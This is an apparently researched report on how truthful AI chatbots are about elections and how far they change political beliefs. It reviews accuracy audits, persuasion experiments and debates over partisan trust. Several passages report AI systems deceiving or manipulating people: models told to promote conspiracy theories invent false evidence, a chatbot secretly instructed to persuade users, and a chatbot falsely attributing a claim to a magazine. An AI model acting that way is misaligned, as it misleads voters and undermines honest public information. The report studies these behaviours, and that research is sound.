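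The order of the facts can mislead too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes Meta AI's answer to a question about whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, then described what had supposedly been reported. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Even without the false attribution, the answer would still have left many readers with the wrong idea.

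A chatbot can leave out information without anyone intending it to. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current AI tools probably benefit the more vocal candidates. A chatbot that draws on whatever is online has more material about a candidate who publishes a lot, so its answers can favor that candidate even if every sentence is true.

Evans and colleagues propose "truthfulness amplification", in which users protect themselves by asking follow-up questions. For example, a user might ask whether a day of their own research would probably change their opinion. A truthful system could not answer "no" if it had left out something important. This should work well for suspicious users, but a voter who doesn't know that three candidates are missing from a list has little reason to ask about them.

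Many political questions also mix facts with values. Whether a town's water contains lead is a factual question, but whether the town can afford new pipes depends partly on what its residents are willing to give up. A truthful system can report the price of the pipes, but it can't settle what residents should give up. Even a purely factual answer involves a judgement about which facts matter. Two chatbots may give the same ten facts and still push readers in different directions if one begins with the cost of the pipes and the other with the effects of lead on children.

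### Who decides what is true?

Any body that enforces the standard will sometimes be wrong. Evans and colleagues worry most about political capture, in which a government or party appoints sympathetic adjudicators and uses them for propaganda or censorship. Mistakes could also become permanent if adjudicators rely on earlier rulings, or on AI systems those rulings approved, because one bad judgement could then shape many later ones.

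They suggest several safeguards. AI systems should be free to express almost any view with suitable caveats. An AI could say that the Earth is flat, for example, if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. Adjudicators should revise their rulings when new evidence appears. Several separate adjudicating bodies would make it harder for anyone to control what counts as true, but would also give interested groups more bodies to try to capture. A decentralized system like Wikipedia might avoid some of this risk.

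Allowing an AI to state any view if it adds a caveat protects unpopular ideas that may turn out to be right. It also weakens the standard, because people may not read the caveat. The Washington Post tested AI-made voter guides in October 2026, and most included a warning that they might be wrong or a suggestion to check an official site, but this often appeared below hundreds of words of confident text.

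### Accuracy tests in 2026

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that early in 2024, experts rated about half of 130 AI answers to election questions as inaccurate. Chatbots have improved a good deal since then, though their measured accuracy depends heavily on the test.

In mid-July 2026, NPR, a US public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested six popular chatbots with internet access. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked each chatbot 30 questions, two about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot rejected the premise.

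On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely than traditional search engines to leave a falsehood unchallenged. NPR counted a search engine as doing this when the only relevant results on its first page repeated the false story. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the search results themselves, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories. Google objected that few people ask such questions, and that some of the answers counted as failures gave useful context.

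Most voters have more ordinary questions. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models about voting procedures in ten US states. In English, 71 percent of answers were accurate and complete, 16 percent were unclear or incomplete, and 12 percent were wrong or outdated. In October, a study by the consultancy Dewey Square Group found a similar error rate in answers about voting logistics from seven AI products (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026). It found that 13.9 percent of these answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

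In a harder test, the Washington Post asked six chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Of the more than 3,000 guides they produced, 48 percent did not name the voter's congressional district, and 22 percent of those that did named the wrong one. Overall, about 41 percent of guides named the right district. Some guides also listed Senate races that did not exist.

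When Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online, several gave misinformation, both before and after the charity had written about the claims. These examples don't show how often chatbots make mistakes. The highest error rate comes from Forum AI, a company that asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

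| Test | Task | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center | Voting and candidates in three states | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Voter guides for particular addresses | Naming the wrong congressional district | 11% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting procedures in ten states | A wrong or outdated answer | 12% |
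| Dewey Square Group | Voting logistics | A wrong or outdated answer | 13.9% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Foreign propaganda | Anything short of a clear, correct debunking | About 25% |
| Forum AI | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |

### Why the results differ

Chatbots seem better at rejecting well-known falsehoods than at finding obscure facts. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about election controversies, such as alleged fraud in postal voting, no model affirmed the misleading claim more than 4 percent of the time. The same models were wrong or out of date on 12 percent of ordinary questions. This is probably because journalists have written many fact-checks about election fraud, while hardly anyone has written about which district a particular farmhouse is in. Research described by NPR also found that AI tools give more inaccurate information on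 topics with many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

Facts that change are even harder for chatbots to get right. DeepSeek's model gave outdated information in 20 percent of its English answers, often from earlier elections. In the States United study, every written answer about Arizona's race for governor was incomplete, compared with 44 percent for Pennsylvania. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and others could still enter.

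Internet access helps chatbots with recent facts but exposes them to bad sources. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district, citing a small website written largely by AI. The website's owner described himself to the Post as "just a guy with a laptop". Under the standard proposed by Evans and colleagues, the error would probably count as negligent, since official maps were available. Other chatbots that rely on the same website will repeat its mistakes.

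The scoring method can change the result as much as the chatbots' behavior does. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) calls the Post's 48 percent an "error rate", but that figure counts guides that named no district. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts only because they usually didn't name one. Ignoring missing answers makes cautious systems look good, while counting them as errors makes those systems look no better than ones that guess.

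Missing answers also distort comparisons over time. The Decoder reports that the share of false answers in NewsGuard's audits rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent a year later, while refusals to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26 to 35 percent, which is worrying but much less than the near doubling in the overall share.

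Long answers are more likely to contain a mistake somewhere. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 96 percent chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 34\%$$

Forum AI's 36 percent is therefore compatible with chatbots getting the great majority of individual facts right. The zero in the States United study may be due partly to luck and partly to easier questions. Even if a test of 300 answers finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 percent. The second round covered three states, down from six in the first.

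Accuracy also varies by chatbot and language. In English, 89 percent of GPT-5.5's answers to de la Fuente and colleagues were accurate and complete, compared with 61 percent of Muse Spark's. Across all six models, the share was 71 percent in English and 55 percent in Spanish. The researchers asked each question only once. They also chose states with recent changes or disputes, so chatbots may do better elsewhere. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports that in another NewsGuard audit, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time.

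How useful a chatbot is to a voter depends on what the voter would have done without it. Velez pointed out that few people will spend hours researching candidates in a county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over AI, but he was no longer sure. Judging by these tests, chatbots are reasonable for asking about a rumour but poor for finding out who is on the ballot.

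### How governments and companies define the aim

Nobody has yet built the system of certifiers and adjudicators that Evans and colleagues described, but the US government has begun to set standards for the AI it buys. In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires LLMs to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to collect enough documentation from vendors to judge whether they comply.

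The first principle is close to the standard in *Truthful AI*, including its treatment of uncertainty. The second is harder to apply neutrally. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, a judgement many Americans would dispute. A later president could keep the wording and choose a different example. The order does not regulate what chatbots tell the public, but a company that wants government contracts may prefer to build one model for everyone.

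The companies describe their aims differently. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, models should rely on evidence and emphasize "positions with the strongest scientific support", as NPR quotes it. Google told the Washington Post that its AI Mode checks claims about elections against trusted data sources. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to give accurate and balanced information and to point out when claims are disputed. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. That goes further than the standard Evans and colleagues thought enforceable, but it relies on Anthropic to judge whether Claude complies.

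Scientific support, trusted sources and political balance often lead to the same answer, but they can conflict. If one party accepts a well-supported finding about vaccines and the other rejects it, a chatbot cannot both follow the evidence and treat the two positions alike. Tests of political balance also do not measure whether answers are true. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares how thorough and helpful the answers are. Such a test can detect a chatbot that writes better essays for one side, but a chatbot that invented statistics equally often for both sides could still score well.

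## Do conversations with a truthful AI change what people believe?

Conversations with chatbots can weaken firmly held beliefs, and experiments suggest that they do so mainly by supplying evidence. But a chatbot instructed to argue for a falsehood is often about as persuasive as one arguing against it, unless it is restricted to accurate claims. People also seldom discuss any particular political topic with a chatbot, which limits how much chatbots can change opinion outside experiments.

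### The conspiracy dialogues

This research began with believers in conspiracy theories, whom many psychologists had thought almost impossible to persuade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The LLM GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in a statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to discuss either the theory or a neutral topic with the LLM. In the discussions of the theory, the LLM was given the participant's reasons and told to change their mind. After three exchanges, which took about eight minutes, everyone rated the statement again.

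In the original analysis, discussing the theory lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral conversation did in one experiment, and by 12.3 points more in another. When the researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after two months, the effect had not faded, whereas the effect of ordinary fact-checks shrinks by more than half within weeks. Belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed also fell slightly. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the LLM's claims as true, 0.8 percent as misleading and none as false.

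In September 2026 Costello and colleagues corrected their data, and the main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. They still report that belief fell by about 20 percent and that the effect lasted two months.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 experiments could not show why the conversations worked. Participants might have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or enjoyed a patient listener, or given in to a flood of fluent text. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. In the first, they changed one feature of the procedure at a time:

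| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original dialogue) | 10.9 |
| They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They told the AI to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to be brief, which halved the length of its replies | 13.8 |
| Participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |
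| The statement that participants rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| They told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it might ask someone who believed in a plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 to think about the victims and the rescue workers. In the other versions, it made about 13 specific factual claims per conversation. One was that the flag on the moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out, which answers the claim that it was waving in the wind.

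The second experiment showed that the AI could reduce belief even without a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue and by 11.8 points after a single message that the AI wrote in reply to the participant's reasons. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

Deference to a machine does not explain the effect either. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found similar reductions when people thought they were talking to a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI. People who trust AI more change their minds more, but people with fairly low trust still moved by almost 11 points in the three experiments that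 *Just the Facts* pools on this question.

Things other than facts may also matter. Each comparison in the table could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so telling people that the AI wants to change their minds could have reduced the effect by a few points without being detected. The instruction to avoid facts also removed several things at once, including precise claims, sources and reasoned rebuttals, so the experiment doesn't show which of them people found convincing.

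### Facts that answer a person's own reasons

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that facts do not persuade people because they believe what they want to. Belief fell by 8 points even among participants who called their theory very or extremely important to their understanding of the world. In the 2024 experiments, belief also fell by more than 10 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 election and about the COVID-19 pandemic, both strongly partisan subjects.

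Kunda's version of motivated reasoning holds up better. In it, people need a plausible case for the conclusion they want, and an AI that rebuts their reasons one by one weakens that case.

AI dialogues have reduced conspiracy beliefs much more than other attempts to correct them. The dialogues averaged 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, according to a review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), while other attempts averaged 0.16 in Stasielowicz's meta-analysis. The most likely reason is that a general rebuttal answers the best-known arguments for a theory, while a particular believer may rely on others. Few people know enough about steel, flags and ballot-counting machines to answer whatever a believer brings up. If that explanation is right, the information deficit model was partly right about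 conspiracy theories, but the missing information differs from person to person.

Persuasion was still far from complete. After the full dialogue in the second experiment, the average participant rated the theory at 66 out of 100, and 77 percent of those who had started above the midpoint stayed at or above it. The participants had also signed up for paid online studies, so the sample may not include the most committed believers.

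An AI also needs evidence, and there may be little early in a crisis. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes similar dialogues about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The dialogues increased trust in the official explanation of Kirk's death but not of the attempt on Trump, perhaps because there was no clear official explanation of the attempt yet. They had no effect on support for political violence, which was already low.

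### Does truth have an advantage?

If evidence persuades people, an AI arguing for the truth should be more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood, because it has more good evidence to use. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an LLM to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

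| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | -12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | -12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | -11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | -17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | -25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | -18.5 |

In the first two rows, truth has no advantage on average. About a quarter of GPT-4o's claims in favour of the theories were false, yet participants rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed. One participant began 49 percent confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and ended 99 percent confident.

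A second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, lowered this person's belief to 10 percent. On average, such corrections left people believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start. Conditions in the experiment were more favorable than in ordinary life, though, because the correction came immediately and went to everyone who had been misled.

The third row, the most important for truthful AI, shows what happened when the AI was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in favour of the theories fell to 6 percent. The rise in belief shrank by roughly two-thirds, while arguing against the theories worked about as well as before. In 15 percent of the conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really try. It often set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations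 fell by 14 points. So truth can have a large advantage, but here it came from restricting the AI, not from the audience's ability to spot lies.

The AI still misled people under that restriction. Belief in the theory rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of restricted conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate. That is more than a third of the rise ordinary GPT-4o produced. The AI could mislead by choosing some true facts and omitting others, which the standard proposed by Evans and colleagues does not rule out. But this AI had been instructed to promote the theory, and a truthful system without that instruction would have no reason to select facts this way.

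One of the four models in the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2, behaved as if it already had a similar restriction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three models mostly obeyed. Of the claims they made for the theories, 41 percent were false for Claude Opus 4.6, 82 percent for Grok 4 and 89 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had explicitly allowed all four models to invent evidence.

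Corrections did better against false claims when people decided what to tell others. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After an AI argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points with any model. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. The posts were hypothetical, but if real ones follow the same pattern, false beliefs that people pick up from an AI would spread less easily than corrections.

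### Persuasiveness and accuracy pull apart

A campaign or a company may want a persuasive AI, but training an AI to persuade can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 LLMs try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They randomly varied the LLMs' instructions, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the LLMs made.

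The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that general instruction, and tailoring the conversation to the person added less than a point. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, around 40 percent of the effect remained.

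These were opinions about policy, which the fact-checks in earlier experiments mostly did not change. A fact-check corrects one claim and leaves readers to work out what the correction means for the policy. The LLMs argued for a conclusion, choosing facts that supported it and explaining how they did so. An AI that only answered questions might not change opinions as much.

The instruction that made LLMs most persuasive also made them less accurate. With it, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent for one version of GPT-4o, and from 70 to 56 percent for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined all the most persuasive features:

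| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The evidence suggests that lying did not make the LLMs more persuasive. When the researchers told one LLM to use made-up information, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, LLMs that made more claims persuaded more people, but for a given number of claims, having more false ones did not help. An LLM that has to produce more than 20 supporting facts in a few minutes may run out of good ones. If so, a truthful AI would lose little persuasiveness by giving up false claims, as long as it had enough true ones to offer. This is consistent with the conspiracy experiments, where telling the LLM to be accurate did not noticeably weaken its arguments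 against the theories.

However, developers will not make a model more accurate just by making it more persuasive. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

### Learning from a chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information rather than an argument. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with search engines. In this study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, some with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and some with a search engine.

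Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research widened the gap between belief in true and in false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02, with an interval from -0.09 to 0.13. That interval extends past 0.05 in both directions, the limit the researchers had set for a negligible difference, so chatbots could still be moderately better or worse, although the researchers call the two methods equally good. Chatbot users finished sooner, in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

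Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found much the same in two national US surveys, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google.

Someone who would have spent 20 minutes searching therefore saves about two minutes by using a chatbot. Someone who would not have looked anything up may learn a good deal if they make an effort. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) examined 397 conversations about political issues and found that fuller explanations were linked to greater knowledge only insofar as they were linked to more engagement from the user. It measured engagement by signs of active reasoning in what the user wrote. This is a correlation, and people who write thoughtfully may simply learn faster.

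### What people ask chatbots about politics

A chatbot can persuade or inform people about a subject only if the subject comes up. Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. Thirty-two percent of chatbot users, or about 13 percent of eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot to research current affairs or political issues before the election. Among all respondents, only 9 percent named chatbots as a source of political information, compared with 54 percent who named television.

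Records of actual conversations suggest that politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9 percent, including requests for help with government forms and benefits. About 65 percent of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, while 9 percent expressed an opinion or made an argument. The collections do not represent all users, but Anthropic found similar figures in an analysis cited by Velez and colleagues. It covered American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections. About 6 percent touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation.

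### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues tested how much a chatbot can persuade people who are using it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with common features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for another eight weeks. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject would fit naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

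Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (interval from about 0 to 0.069), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also treated one survey question as a ballot measure and estimated that hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation by 21 points.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news stories and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject.

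Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Among people the persuasion reached, the estimated effect was 0.068, double the overall figure but less than a fifth of the 0.36 for the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Many came weeks before the final survey, while people in the open conversation gave their opinions immediately afterwards. If the effect of an open conversation fades as it did in the month-long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, 0.36 would shrink to about 0.14.

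### What this implies for truthful answers

The experiment tested an AI with a hidden aim, so it does not directly show what a truthful AI would do. But its lesson about opportunity still applies, because a chatbot that waits for questions cannot tell people about things they never ask about. It has even less opportunity than the hidden persuader, which was instructed to bring its subject up. On the researchers' platform, immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent. If 5 percent of the residents of the town with lead pipes ask a chatbot about their water, and each becomes 13 points more confident that it contains lead, the town's average confidence rises by only 0.65 points, because the chatbot, like fact-checks, reaches too few people.

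A truthful AI's message is less likely to be this weak, because it has nothing to hide and can spend its whole reply on the question. A hidden persuader has to be brief, or its users will notice. Even this restrained one seemed slightly more biased to users than the ordinary chatbot, and they were less willing to recommend it. Someone who asks whether the water is safe also wants to know the answer, unlike someone who asks for help with a budget and gets a remark about basic income. The learning experiments are therefore a better guide to what happens once a person has asked a question.

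The field experiment also measured opinion on only one policy, while a truthful AI would answer questions on every subject for years. Small gains in knowledge across many subjects could be valuable together, but nobody has measured this. People who ask a chatbot about politics are probably already the most interested in politics, so those who most need the answers may not ask.

### From opinions to actions

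A better-informed opinion improves a collective decision only if people act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, in experiments with 14,779 British adults. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

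The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few conditions, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5, but the second experiment gave a more specific reason to doubt that the two effects go together. Of the eight strategies it tested, supplying information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act, and 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

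The researchers suggest that persuading people and mobilizing them are different tasks. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. In the town with lead pipes, facts about the water might win over sceptics, while residents who already want new pipes need a reason to turn up and vote.

Information still produced a large effect, so a truthful AI could probably get people to act as well as inform them. But every LLM in these experiments asked people for a signature, which a chatbot that only answers questions would not do. People could also sign the online petition in a minute, straight after the conversation, while residents would have to remember the chatbot's answer until the day of the vote.

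## Will opposed parties trust the same AI?

Most participants in persuasion experiments had no strong opinion about which party, if any, a chatbot favours, but politicians and company owners are now giving people reasons to form one. If only one party's supporters trust an AI system, its accurate answers may leave the two sides further apart. It is also a problem if everyone trusts the system too much, because they will all accept its mistakes.

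### The argument that AI will bring opinions together

The philosopher Dan Williams made the hopeful case in March 2026, in an essay called *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes its main claim, that LLMs are a "technocratising force" and "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Going by summaries from the Ukrainian news site Hvylya and from AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus*, the argument has five premises:

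1. Social media took influence away from experts. Anyone can publish there, likes and reposts reward a good performance, and the algorithms often favour alarming and divisive posts because these hold people's attention.
2. LLMs mostly agree with experts, because companies train them to be accurate and useful.
3. LLMs explain expert opinion better than experts usually do. They have time for one person's particular doubts, and they don't talk down to anyone.
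4. People like getting information this way, so they will keep asking.
5. Companies have good commercial reasons not to slant the answers, since customers of every political view need reliable information and a reputation for bias is expensive.

If all five are true, people who now follow different commentators will get similar answers from LLMs, and those answers will be closer to the evidence than what they see on social media. Williams compares LLMs with social media feeds, not with an ideal source, so a few errors do not defeat his argument. He calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own extensive use of LLMs.

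Some independent evidence suggests that LLMs agree with experts. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 LLMs with a panel of leading economists who had judged 885 statements since 2011. The models usually leaned the same way as the economists, but did worse on statements that divided the panel. In the conspiracy dialogues, believers changed their minds when an AI responded to the reasons they gave, which supports the premise about explanation.

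The premise that people will keep asking chatbots is weaker, at least for politics, which makes up only a few percent of recorded chatbot conversations. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news, and that AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to change them. By contrast, Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes a Financial Times column by John Burn-Murdoch, who used data from a large US election survey to argue that social media is populist and polarising while AI may be the opposite.

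### Expert error and private control

Williams concedes that experts are sometimes wrong and that it could be dangerous if everyone came to think alike. If voters all took their views from one AI, they would share any mistake made by the experts it relied on, and fewer people would listen to dissenters who might have noticed the mistake.

AI could also weaken the authority of individual experts. Page (2026) predicts this in *Power to the laypeople!* and gives the example of Didier Raoult, the French scientist who insisted during the COVID-19 pandemic that the drug hydroxychloroquine worked. When challenged in a television debate, Raoult replied that he was a doctor and a scientist. A viewer with a chatbot can ask what the trials found instead of just accepting or rejecting his word. This is compatible with Williams's argument, because an AI that follows the consensus of a field would strengthen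 the field against any one member who disagrees with it, including the occasional member who is right.

A more political worry is that an AI's owners could steer its answers. Williams replies that slanted answers would drive customers away. This is plausible for a company that sells to everyone, but less so for one that could attract one party's supporters by pleasing them. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of slanted news would apply to such a company as well as to a newspaper.

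### Telling people that ChatGPT is against their party

An AI can get a reputation for bias even if nobody has steered it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) gives examples of attacks from different political camps. Donald Trump has called AI "woke", and Elon Musk has blamed woke training data. Prominent Democrats have criticised AI for reproducing bias against social groups, and some activists on the left want people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how such attacks affect an AI's ability to correct people.

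Around the New Year of 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, people saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

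| What people saw first | Average fall in agreement with the belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| A notice that AI can be biased, with no direction given | About the same | None detected |
| A message that ChatGPT's training data lean against their party | 0.93 | 23% (9 to 35%) |
| The same message, plus the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16 to 40%) |

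Among people who saw no message, 34.4 percent gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who saw the strongest message. The messages worked on both Democrats and Republicans, and on people who had said beforehand that they trusted AI. The strongest message also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again and less supportive of politicians using it to learn about policy.

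The details about Altman were all true. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw one of him with Trump at the White House. A critic can therefore use accurate facts to make the same company look like an enemy of either party.

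People who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued more in the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign of motivated reasoning. But a person with no party loyalty would also question an adviser more closely after hearing that it was biased, so we can't tell from the transcripts whether motivated reasoning was the cause.

Encouragingly, the AI kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect even when it was directly attacked just before the conversation. Outside an experiment, though, people may hear such attacks for years, and those who believe them can choose not to use the chatbot. In the experiment, the economists' view also counted as correct on all six topics. One of the "misconceptions" was that the federal government should balance its budget as a household does. That is partly an opinion about what governments ought to do, so people who resisted the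 AI on that topic were not necessarily mistaken.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

On Musk's social network X, people can already choose between AI fact-checkers. A user who doubts a post can reply and tag Grok, which Musk's company makes, or its competitor Perplexity, and the chatbot answers in public. According to the news site Indicator, asking whether a post was true was the most common request to Grok in its first six months on the network. The service may be drawing users away from Community Notes, the corrections that X users write themselves.

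Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks from February to September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while users who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. So AI use is already divided by party, at least on X, which shares an owner with Grok.

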